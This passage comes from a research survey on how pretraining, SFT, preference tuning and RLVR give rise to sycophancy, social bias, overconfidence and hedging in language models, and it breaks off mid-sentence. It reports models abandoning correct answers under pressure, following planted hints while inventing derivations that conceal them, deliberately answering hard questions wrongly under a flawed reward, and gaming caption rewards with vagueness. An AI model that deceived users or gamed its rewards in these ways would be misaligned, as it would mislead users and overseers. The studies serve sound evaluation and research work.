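*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a test of social stereotypes. During pretraining, smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters. The test spreads stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, so these models scored close to zero for bias, although other tests found bias in them.

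A better prompt can solve part of the problem. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) could extract an answer from Olmo 3's base model only about 55% of the time when they asked it a question directly. The figure rose above 99% when they presented the question as the next item in a document of worked exam solutions, a kind of text that a base model can continue. The model's accuracy still limited them, since they could use only questions that it got right reasonably often.

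A base model's measured sycophancy can differ greatly between tests, so no single test gives its overall rate. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model flipped on 0.3% of usable questions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the same model with written answers to mathematical and medical questions, followed by up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. They report that it abandoned correct answers 59% of the time. They had filtered out incoherent answers, and a concession may be a reasonable way for a base model to continue an argument in which someone keeps citing evidence.

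### How firmly a model holds its answer

Even when both models can take the test, a flip rate combines how far the cue moves a model with how sure the model was beforehand. Yao and colleagues separate the two. For a question that the model gets right on its own, let the gap be the log odds of the right answer against the wrong one that the user will suggest. Then

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

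and the model can only flip if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose that before the user suggests a wrong answer, a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 20%, a gap of 1.1 in natural log-odds. Its tuned version gives them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. If the suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the wrong answer in both models, the base model flips to the wrong answer and the tuned model doesn't. Judging by the flip rate, tuning seems to have fixed the problem, although the suggestion moved both models equally. This can easily happen because tuning often raises the probability a model gives its preferred answer, whether or not that answer is right.

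Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 models from five lineages and varied who made the suggestion. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and moved further toward a claim from a professor of the subject than toward one from an unreliable source. The tuned versions ranked the sources in the same order. This fits the results from Gupta and colleagues, whose base models showed a clear signal only when the user suggested an answer. Such deference isn't obviously an error, because in ordinary text a professor's claim about the right answer is usually good evidence.

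The results were different when the researchers challenged a model's answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models largely kept their answers, but every tuned model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident. When the objection named another answer, most tuned models gave up answers they were confident in about as often as answers they were less confident in. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence should be less likely to give up answers it is more confident in.

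"Sycophancy" covers at least two errors, which comparing base and tuned models can trace to different stages of training. Perez and colleagues put the user's opinion before the question, and base models already defer to the user in that setting. Sharma and colleagues also challenged models after they had answered, and tuning matters more in that case.

### Base models that have read chatbots

The comparison also assumes that tuned models have not influenced the base model's pretraining data. That was roughly true in 2022. Since then, chatbot output has spread across the web, and some developers add it to pretraining data on purpose. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why Qwen's base model flips so often, though they could not test it.

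Comparing a base model with its tuned version can miss the role of rewards given to another model. Suppose raters' preferences make one chatbot sycophantic, its conversations end up on the web, and another developer pretrains on them. The new base model will be sycophantic whenever the prompt looks like a chat. Its own preference tuning may add nothing, because the model is already about as sycophantic as the reward favors. The comparison would then find equal sycophancy before and after tuning, which would point to pretraining. That would be correct for this model, but the sycophancy in its pretraining data would have come from the first chatbot's rewards.

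Contamination can't explain everything. Anthropic's 2022 models and the PaLM base models were already sycophantic, and they predate ChatGPT's release. Qwen's base model also doesn't behave like an assistant in every respect. In Yao and colleagues' test, it gave in to a plain objection less often than its tuned version did. But finding the error in a recent base model no longer rules out a reward as the error's original source.

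### Following the stages in between

Comparing only the base model and the final tuned model treats all of tuning as one step. Researchers can compare individual stages using the published versions of Olmo 3, which Karouzos and colleagues used to trace the loss of variety. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on the 7-billion-parameter model before tuning, after SFT, after preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

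| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers after rebuttals | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Flatters or validates the user in advice | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

Yang and colleagues also tested two other model families. Preference tuning increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average, and the models after SFT were about as sycophantic overall as the final models. They conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause. The table supports this for preference tuning but not for rewards in general, because Olmo 3's largest rise in siding with the user's opinion in any stage after the base model, nearly 12 points, came during RLVR.

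*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same model, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and then stayed level through RLVR. The two studies used different tests, and sycophancy doesn't have a single rate that rises or falls.

The second study also goes beyond comparing released versions. Its researchers trained 15 models with DPO, each on responses from a different pair of models, with one supplying the chosen responses and the other the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the model supplying the chosen responses was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though the data were neutral. Preference tuning can thus pass on sycophancy without any rater having preferred a sycophantic response, so a rise in sycophancy at the DPO stage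 doesn't by itself show that raters like flattery.

**Concealed hints.** Dhoot and colleagues studied a different error, using a hint without disclosing it, in the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 that reason before answering. They put a wrong answer in metadata above each question, and a judge model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using it. They used 100 questions that all four versions could answer, with 20 attempts at each. The middle column subtracts how often the model chose the same wrong answer without the hint.

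| Stage | Gave the planted answer | Increase due to the hint (points) | Share of followers that concealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 4 | 78% |
| SFT | 19% | 19 | 43% |
| DPO | 15% | 11 | 57% |
| RLVR | 10% | 7 | 51% |

SFT produced most of the hint-following, and the two later stages reduced it. After SFT, the model often followed hints openly, as when it wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why." After DPO, when it followed a hint, it was more likely to invent a derivation that ended at the planted answer. But it also followed fewer hints, so concealed following stayed at roughly 8% or 9% of all attempts, and the drop was mostly in open following.

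Dhoot and colleagues rightly don't conclude from the base model's 78% that concealment comes from pretraining and that SFT cures it. The base model often wrote the planted letter with no reasoning, or gave its answer before its reasoning. The judge counted these cases as concealment because the reasoning didn't mention the hint, even though the model had written hardly any reasoning that could have mentioned it.

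Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice impossible statistics. In a simulated work chat, an analyst disagrees with three other sources about a figure such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, the analyst reports 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The correct interval for that sample is about 73.3% to 76.7%. When asked to review only this claim, the final Olmo model found the flaw 97% of the time.

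In the chat, the same model discounted the claim only partly. The analyst had 51% of the four sources' combined influence on its estimates when the interval was impossible, 65% when it was valid, and 17% when the analyst gave no method or statistics. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate from 0 (matching the other sources) to 1 (matching the analyst). A model that detected the problem should score much lower with impossible statistics than with valid ones. Averaged over this scenario and two others, about advertising and disease, the difference was 0.02 after SFT, 0.02 after DPO, and 0.05 and 0.06 after two rounds of RLVR. The later stages therefore didn't cause this error, and may have reduced it very slightly. Pradhan and Goley didn't test the base model, so the error could come from pretraining or SFT.

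**Social bias.** The results differ again for stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues studied more than 780 versions of several models, including OLMo 2 but not Olmo 3. They compared the probabilities the models gave to paired sentences, such as one calling a country's people lazy and another calling them diligent. This test works on base models too, because it doesn't require them to follow instructions.

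In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning the basics of language. The bias was stronger for word pairs that occurred together more often in the pretraining text. Tuning then changed the bias only modestly. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

The researchers also swapped activations between base and tuned models. They scrambled the word for the social group, which weakened the stereotype, and then restored one activation at a time. Activations from the base model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as its own did, and the reverse was also true. This is better evidence of inheritance than two similar scores, which could come from different internal causes. However, the experiment only measures which sentence a model assigns a higher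 probability. A tuned model could keep that preference without showing it in its answers to users' questions.

### Designing a sound comparison

A comparison that avoids these problems would need the following steps.

1. **Use a format that both models can follow.** Score the probabilities of fixed answers where possible, and otherwise present the task to the base model as a document to continue. Run the tuned model in that format too, as well as in its chat template, so that a difference in format doesn't pass for a difference in training.

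2. **Check that the models know the answers.** Ask each question without the cue and with its options in several orders, and keep only those that both models get right every time. A model that always picks the same letter will fail this check. Report how many questions remain, and compare rates rather than counts.

3. **Include a neutral mention of the wrong answer.** Yao and colleagues used the sentence "One of the listed options is B." If a model moves toward B after reading this, some of its apparent deference is only a response to seeing the letter.

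4. **Measure the push as well as the flips.** Compare the models on questions where they started out about equally sure, and test claims in the prompt separately from objections in conversation.

5. **Test every stage, in several lineages, on the same questions.** Two stages can have the same flip rate and flip on different questions, so check whether the earlier stage predicts which answers will change later. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to 741 versions of models from 30 lineages.

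6. **Search the pretraining data for tuned-model text.** This requires an open dataset such as Olmo's. Ideally, train two small base models, one with that text and one without it, and tune them identically.

7. **Vary the reward alone.** Start several runs from the same SFT model, with the same prompts, number of steps and optimization pressure. In one, use the developer's reward. In another, adjust it so that distorted and undistorted responses of equal quality earn the same. Repeat both with several random seeds.

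Only the last step tests the reward-incentive explanation directly. Suppose a model flips 5% of the time before tuning, 40% after SFT, and 50% after further training with the developer's reward, but 42% if that training uses the neutral reward instead. SFT then added 35 points, further training added 2 whichever reward the developers used, and the reward's preference for the error added 8. Comparing only the base and final models would show that tuning added 45 points, but not how many of them came from the reward.

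## Overconfidence: testing whether the reward pays for it

Researchers have studied the causes of overconfidence more closely than those of any other systematic error. Some have changed the reward while keeping the rest of the training fixed, which comparisons of base and tuned models don't do. Overconfidence is still common in current models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could pick out the answer that a teenager had written. For five of the six, stated confidence was unrelated to whether the model was right, or was higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed so reliably between models that a confidence score revealed more about which model had answered than about the answer.

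### Where token probabilities become overconfident

By 2023, several groups had reported that base models were well calibrated and tuned models were not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace the finding to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and Tian and colleagues (2023). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that calibration got worse even when accuracy improved. Much of this early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where researchers treat the probability of the answer letter as the model's confidence.

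Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in five newer pairs of models, tested on about 22,000 factual questions. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95, while each tuned model gave 560 to 2,061. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Their measure of confidence may exaggerate the change because it averages over all the tokens in an answer. If the one informative token in a sentence has a probability of 50% and the thirteen others have a probability of 100%, the answer scores 0.95. Tuned models that reply in full sentences would therefore look more confident than base models that reply with a name.

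Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the model's confidence in the meaning of an answer. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

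The researchers propose that training a model to predict text corrects any miscalibration that the model can easily learn to correct. To become less confident in "Paris", a model has to lower the probability of every opening that leads to that answer, so before it writes anything, it must be able to predict roughly how likely it is to answer "Paris". The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict the spread of a base model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-ons predicted this spread well, the base model was also well calibrated.

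A model that reasons before answering usually can't predict which answer it will reach, so its calibration should fail. It did fail on mathematics, but base models became *under*confident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of the 50 samples gave it. Calibration can therefore fail without any reward, but this result doesn't explain overconfidence.

Text prediction and reward training favor different behavior. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. Text prediction penalizes a model least if it gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that model gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a model that always answers A gets 0.60, so the reward favors more certainty than the evidence supports.

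*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning in general. It extends the argument to direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, whatever the right probabilities are.

Comparisons of single training stages mostly agree that preference tuning worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were fairly well calibrated, but the version after direct preference optimization (DPO) was badly miscalibrated. Huang and colleagues followed LLaMA-3.1-8B through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they attribute more of the problem to SFT than Nakkiran and colleagues do. In their account, SFT concentrated the model's probabilities on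 fewer first tokens, and preference tuning then widened the top answer's lead until many wrong answers had probabilities above 0.95. When they limited how far DPO could widen that lead in Mistral-7B, near-certain errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

Xie and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034, while the other two methods made the model's confidence less reliable. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so they present this result as SFT repairing the damage from that earlier training. But their training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right. SFT therefore trained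 the model's confidence directly, which could have reduced the error whatever its cause.

Reinforcement learning doesn't make a model's confidence useless, either. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems using SFT, RLVR, or distillation, in which a stronger model guides the student's own attempts token by token. They tested whether confidence separates successes from failures, a different question from whether it matches accuracy.

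Before reasoning, the RLVR model was more confident on a solved problem than on an unsolved one only 32% of the time, where chance is 50%. (Confidence was measured by how concentrated the probabilities for its first token were, which is a weak basis for judging a whole problem.) After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the three models'. Voting among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the accuracy of each of the other two by about five points.

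### Confidence stated in words

A right-or-wrong reward favors certainty in the token probabilities, but the reward is the same whether the model writes "95% sure" or "70% sure". Token probabilities and written confidence therefore have to be diagnosed separately. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both in six pairs of base and tuned models. They asked about each of a question's four options. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so a model that always stated 85% confidence would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.60. The table gives the average ECE across the six pairs.

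| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, most of the final error appears with tuning, while in the last two, about two thirds is already present in the base models. Some of that early error may not be overconfidence, because a base model may produce a percentage without judging anything, and ECE doesn't show whether stated confidence is too high or too low.

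One early result is hard to explain if the reward causes overconfidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, reports that researchers found in 2023 that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), token probabilities were worse calibrated but stated percentages were better. The newer models in the table don't show this improvement. The review attributes this to both the training text, where some expressions of confidence are more common than others, and the preference data.

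*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) offers a way to check the first of these. It retrieves the training examples closest to a question's content and those closest to the wording of the confidence request, then compares how much each set influenced the confidence level the model stated. If the second set had more influence, the model is probably copying how people talk about confidence instead of judging its answer.

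### What reward models prefer

If rewards cause stated overconfidence, reward models should score confident responses higher even when the answer is bad. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this using RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with one response in each pair marked as better.

1. Put an instruction before each question that asks for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10.
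2. Make two copies of one response. Add a random score from 7 to 10 to the first copy, and a random score from 0 to 3 to the second.
3. Score both copies with the reward model. The answers are identical, so any difference comes from the stated confidence.
4. Do this for the better response in each pair and again for the worse one.

The last step is essential because high confidence in a good answer deserves a higher reward. A sound reward model would give a higher reward to the confident copy of the better response and to the unsure copy of the worse one. The models Leng and colleagues tested consistently gave a higher reward to the confident copy of both. When the researchers attached a high confidence score to the worse response and a low one to the better response, the reward models ranked the worse response higher far more often than they had without the confidence scores.

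The probe shows that the reward models prefer high confidence scores, but not why. Preference data generally contain no confidence scores, so raters are very unlikely to have taught the models this preference directly. The models may have learned to favor confident wording and generalized from that to high scores. They may also have inherited the preference from the language models they were built from.

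In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked at wording, comparing a reward model with the raters whose preferences it was trained on. They gave the model, from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant, questions about capital cities followed by answer openings such as "I think it's". They also counted emphatic and hedged wording in the raters' preference data.

| Wording | Average reward | Share of chosen responses with it | Share of rejected responses with it |
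|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's …") | 4.03 | – | – |
| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's …") | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged ("I think it's …") | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The raters and the reward model were biased against hedging, but neither favored emphatic statements over plain ones. This bias can still produce overconfidence, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment with trivia questions, participants relied on nearly 90% of answers with plain openings, about as many as with emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

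In direct comparisons, the raters preferred hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 55 to 45 should produce a score difference of 0.2, but this reward model scored plain openings 5.89 points above hedged ones, or odds of about 360 to 1. The comparison is rough because the probe used unfinished answers, while the raters saw whole responses. Even so, the reward model appears to have greatly exaggerated the raters' slight preference. That preference may be partly reasonable, because the hedged responses may also have been worse.

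The tuned models' wording changed in the direction this reward would push it. OpenAI's base model davinci and its instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 hedged more than they emphasized, while text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, emphasized more than it hedged. LLaMA-2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and on four others that were close to the best available. Each answer came in a direct form ("The answer is …") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …"). A good reward model should rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer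 reduced their accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues also labeled answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. They avoided a 0-to-10 scale because some reward models favored particular numbers, which may have affected the earlier probe. They then checked whether each reward model favored higher confidence on questions it had ranked correctly. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for one of the newer models. In the better reward models, the preference for confidence depends weakly on whether the answer is right.

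The researchers then removed the bias inside the reward models. They subtracted the average activation on direct answers from the average on hedged answers, which gives a direction, p, for hedging. They changed every activation h before the model computed its score:

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along that direction. All five reward models then penalized hedging less. They scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly, which is the desired pattern. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

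Removing the directions for the confidence labels worked less well. At α = 1, the correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model built on Qwen, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in one built on Llama. In the Llama model, the preference for high confidence apparently overlapped with information about whether the answer was correct, and the correction removed both. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models learn these preferences during training.

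### Training with a corrected reward

Leng and colleagues did test that link. They trained language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, using either an ordinary reward model or a recalibrated one, which they had trained further to prefer high stated confidence on better responses and low stated confidence on worse ones. The table gives the average ECE of stated confidence over six sets of questions, which the models answered without reasoning.

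| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| PPO, recalibrated reward model, same prompts as above | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model. Recalibrating it lowered ECE on all six sets of questions for both language models, with little change in accuracy. The second and third rows also fit the reward explanation. The ordinary reward model could affect stated confidence only when the prompts asked for it, and ECE was higher when they did.

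These differences are small next to the error before PPO. On grade-school mathematics, the Llama model after SFT got 12% of its answers right and had an ECE of 0.86, so it must have stated a confidence of about 98% on average. This model had not yet been trained on a reward, though the example answers it learned from may have come from models that had. Ordinary PPO then lowered Llama's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, counting those with reasoning, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse than SFT did. Accuracy seems to have risen more than confidence, which was already high.

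Recalibrating the reward model removed about a fifth of the expected calibration error (ECE). That fifth probably overstates how much the ordinary reward model's preference for high confidence had contributed, because the recalibrated model rewards low confidence on poor answers instead of being neutral about confidence.

A second method keeps the ordinary reward model and adjusts its scores. The reward model scores the answer with the stated confidence deleted, and then

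reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a below-average answer, the signs reverse. This lowered the average ECE to 0.33 for Llama and 0.35 for Mistral.

However, stating confidence honestly doesn't always maximize the reward under this rule. The reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so a model whose expected score is even slightly above average does best by stating 100%.

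### Why a squared penalty makes honesty pay

Damani and colleagues' reward, which brought ECE down to 0.03 on the questions they trained on, uses a curve instead. It is based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If the model states a confidence of c, it earns

1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average works out to

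average reward = p² − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. Say a model has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Raising confidence from 70% to 95% increases the reward by 0.09 when the model is right and reduces it by 0.41 when the model is wrong, which happens often enough to lower the average reward. A plain right-or-wrong reward would average 0.70 in every row.

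The reward also needs to include the point for a right answer. With the squared penalty alone, a model that states its true chance p of being right averages −p × (1 − p). The maximum is zero, which the model reaches when it is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. The easy way to score zero is to give an absurd answer and state a confidence of 0%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small Qwen model was trained with the penalty alone on four datasets, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all of them.

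Doubling the penalty while keeping the point for correctness causes a milder version of the problem. The best average reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model gets more reward by deliberately getting hard questions wrong. On one dataset, accuracy on the hardest questions was 10% with this reward and 21% with a plain right-or-wrong reward. On the easiest questions, it was 53% and 63%, respectively.

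The main experiment by Tan and colleagues used eight rewards that don't encourage this trick. Under seven of them, a model earns the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right, but the penalties for misstating it differ. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right. One of the seven lowers its average reward by 0.022 if it overstates that chance by 20 points and by 0.032 if it understates it by 20 points. Another lowers it by 0.055 for the same overstatement and 0.038 for the same understatement. The eighth reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it penalizes neither.

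Across three small models and several datasets, models trained with rewards that penalized overstatement lightly tended to overstate their confidence more than the others. In the one exception, many badly formatted answers had distorted the accuracy figures. This comparison is the closest thing to a dose-response test of the reward, and even modest differences in the penalty shifted the models' stated confidence.

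The plain right-or-wrong reward, which Tan and colleagues treat as the extreme case of leniency, produced the most overconfidence. But this reward ignores stated confidence, so it can't have selected for overstatement. The overconfidence must have come from the starting model or arisen as a side effect of training. The same reasoning applies to scoring that gives no credit for abstaining, which rewards guessing but not sounding sure about the guess.

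A calibration reward also has to target something the model can estimate. Before reasoning, a model can estimate only how often it would solve the problem, while afterward it can judge one particular answer. If it solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the first estimate should be about 63% every time, and the second should be high in the five successes and low in the three failures. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state both estimates and rewarded each against its own target. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut ECE on mathematics by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single estimate.

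The starting model limits what such rewards can do. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked models trained with three calibration rewards. ECE improved, but the models got worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The models tried only a few confidence values on each question, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses a model produces. SFT beforehand doubled the number of values they tried and improved both measures.

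### The chat format as a rival cause

Tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appears in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of the four options one at a time, so the models they tested hadn't chosen the assistant's answers themselves. Confidence was still higher for the assistant's answer in all 18 combinations of model and measure. The size of the effect varied widely. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model.

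Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since a model that defers to users should trust the user's answer more, though a user who asks whether an answer is right may also be inviting doubt. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. Tuning and the chat template together had raised it by about 0.22, so the effect of judging its own answer is large enough to account for much of that increase.

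The reward could still be a cause. Preference tuning scores only what the assistant writes, so a reward for confident responses would teach a model to be confident specifically about the assistant's answers. SFT could teach the same thing without a reward, because the assistant in its examples is usually right. The experiment used only finished models, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Repeating it on a model before and after preference tuning would be inexpensive and informative.

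Two other findings are less direct evidence against the reward as the cause. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that changing ten internal components greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence, and that these components respond little to whether the answer is correct. The paper examined only tuned models, so the components could have formed at any stage of training.

Models often give different answers to paraphrases of the same question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that spreading a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases gave a better guide to correctness than drawing them all from one wording. A model can therefore look certain partly because researchers asked their question in only one way.

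### How much the reward explains

The reward is a likely cause of overconfident token probabilities, because it favors them and, in the clearest comparison of training stages, the damage appeared at preference tuning. It explains overconfidence in stated percentages less well, because models already heavily overstated their confidence after SFT alone, and correcting the reward model removed only about a fifth of the error. Damani and colleagues' reward removed nearly all of the error on familiar questions, so changing the reward can correct an error that the reward mostly didn't cause.

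Reluctance to hedge lies between the two. Reward models penalize hedging heavily, and models hedge less after RLHF, but none of these studies changed only that preference and retrained the model. The correction from Fein and colleagues makes that experiment possible. Researchers could start two runs from the same SFT model, use the same reward model in both, and remove the hedging direction in one. If both models then hedge equally rarely, the reward's penalty on hedging didn't cause their reluctance.

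## Hedging in answers and in forecasts

Language models hedge both in their wording and in their forecasts, and the two behaviors may have different causes. Hedged wording is saying "there appears to be a dog" instead of "there is a dog." Preference tuning made one model do this more than twice as often as before, even though many reward models penalize hedged answers. In forecasts, hedging means giving probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% for a kind of event that happens 85% of the time. The developers of a leading forecasting system complain that language models do this.

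### Hedged wording

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and changed their style but not their claims. They replaced "there is" with "there appears to be" and added stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image." Three AI judges then scored both versions.

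| Judge | Score, original | Score, edited | Flagged as hallucinated, original | Flagged as hallucinated, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54 of 96 | 51 of 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60 of 96 | 59 of 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61 of 96 | 58 of 96 |

All three judges gave the edited answers significantly higher scores. But the edits combined hedges with stock openings, so the judges may have been rewarding either one. Some of the increase may also be deserved, because the judges found hallucinations in more than half of the original answers, and a hedged false claim is less misleading than a firm one.

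The same preference appeared in training data. In pairs of responses that AI judges had labeled, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and it wrote "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. Part of the increase may come from length, because AI judges often favor longer responses, which have room for more hedges.

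Liang and colleagues also ran DPO on the same pool of responses with different labels, which favored the response whose content the image supported better, according to features inside the model. This reduced hallucinations more than the AI judges' labels did, which suggests that the judges' stylistic preferences had limited the reduction.

Hedging can also pay when a grader has no taste for it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for long image captions. A judge model lists the differences between the trained model's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and lowers the reward for each error. A model could avoid errors under this scheme by writing "a red or orange awning." The designers therefore told the judge to count vagueness as an error wherever the image is clear. They also multiply the reward by

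exp(−c × (number of vague phrases − free allowance))

when a caption exceeds its allowance, which depends on its length. If c were 0.2, three vague phrases too many would cut the reward to 55% of its value.

The designers describe vagueness as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. A model can also avoid errors by saying less. The designers found that when the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the trained model wrote much shorter captions, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts.

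The size of the penalties also mattered. The designers sorted errors into three levels of severity and tried different weights, leaving out the extra penalty on vague phrases.

| Weights, from least to most severe | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties for severe errors made the model more cautious. The runs differed only in the reward, so this is good evidence that a reward can cause caution. However, the table reports omissions rather than hedges.

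A simple model shows why rewards can push in either direction. Suppose a grader deducts one point for a false firm claim, h points for a vague claim, and nothing for a true firm claim. If the model has a probability p of being right, a firm claim costs it 1 − p points on average, so vagueness pays when

h < 1 − p

If h is 0, the model should hedge whenever it has any doubt. If h is 0.2, it should hedge when it is less than 80% sure, and if h is 1, it should never hedge. The reward models that penalize hedged answers act like graders with a high h. The error-counting reward for captions would have had a low h without its special penalties, and the AI judges of image answers may even have had a negative one. Whether preference tuning rewards hedging therefore depends on who grades and how, so we can't tell just from knowing that a model went through it.

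### Forecasts close to 50%

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that answers yes-or-no questions about future events. Several copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, search the news independently, and each states a probability. The system combines ten of these forecasts and then pushes the result away from 50% with a correction called Platt scaling. In the version used here, this raises the odds to a fixed power:

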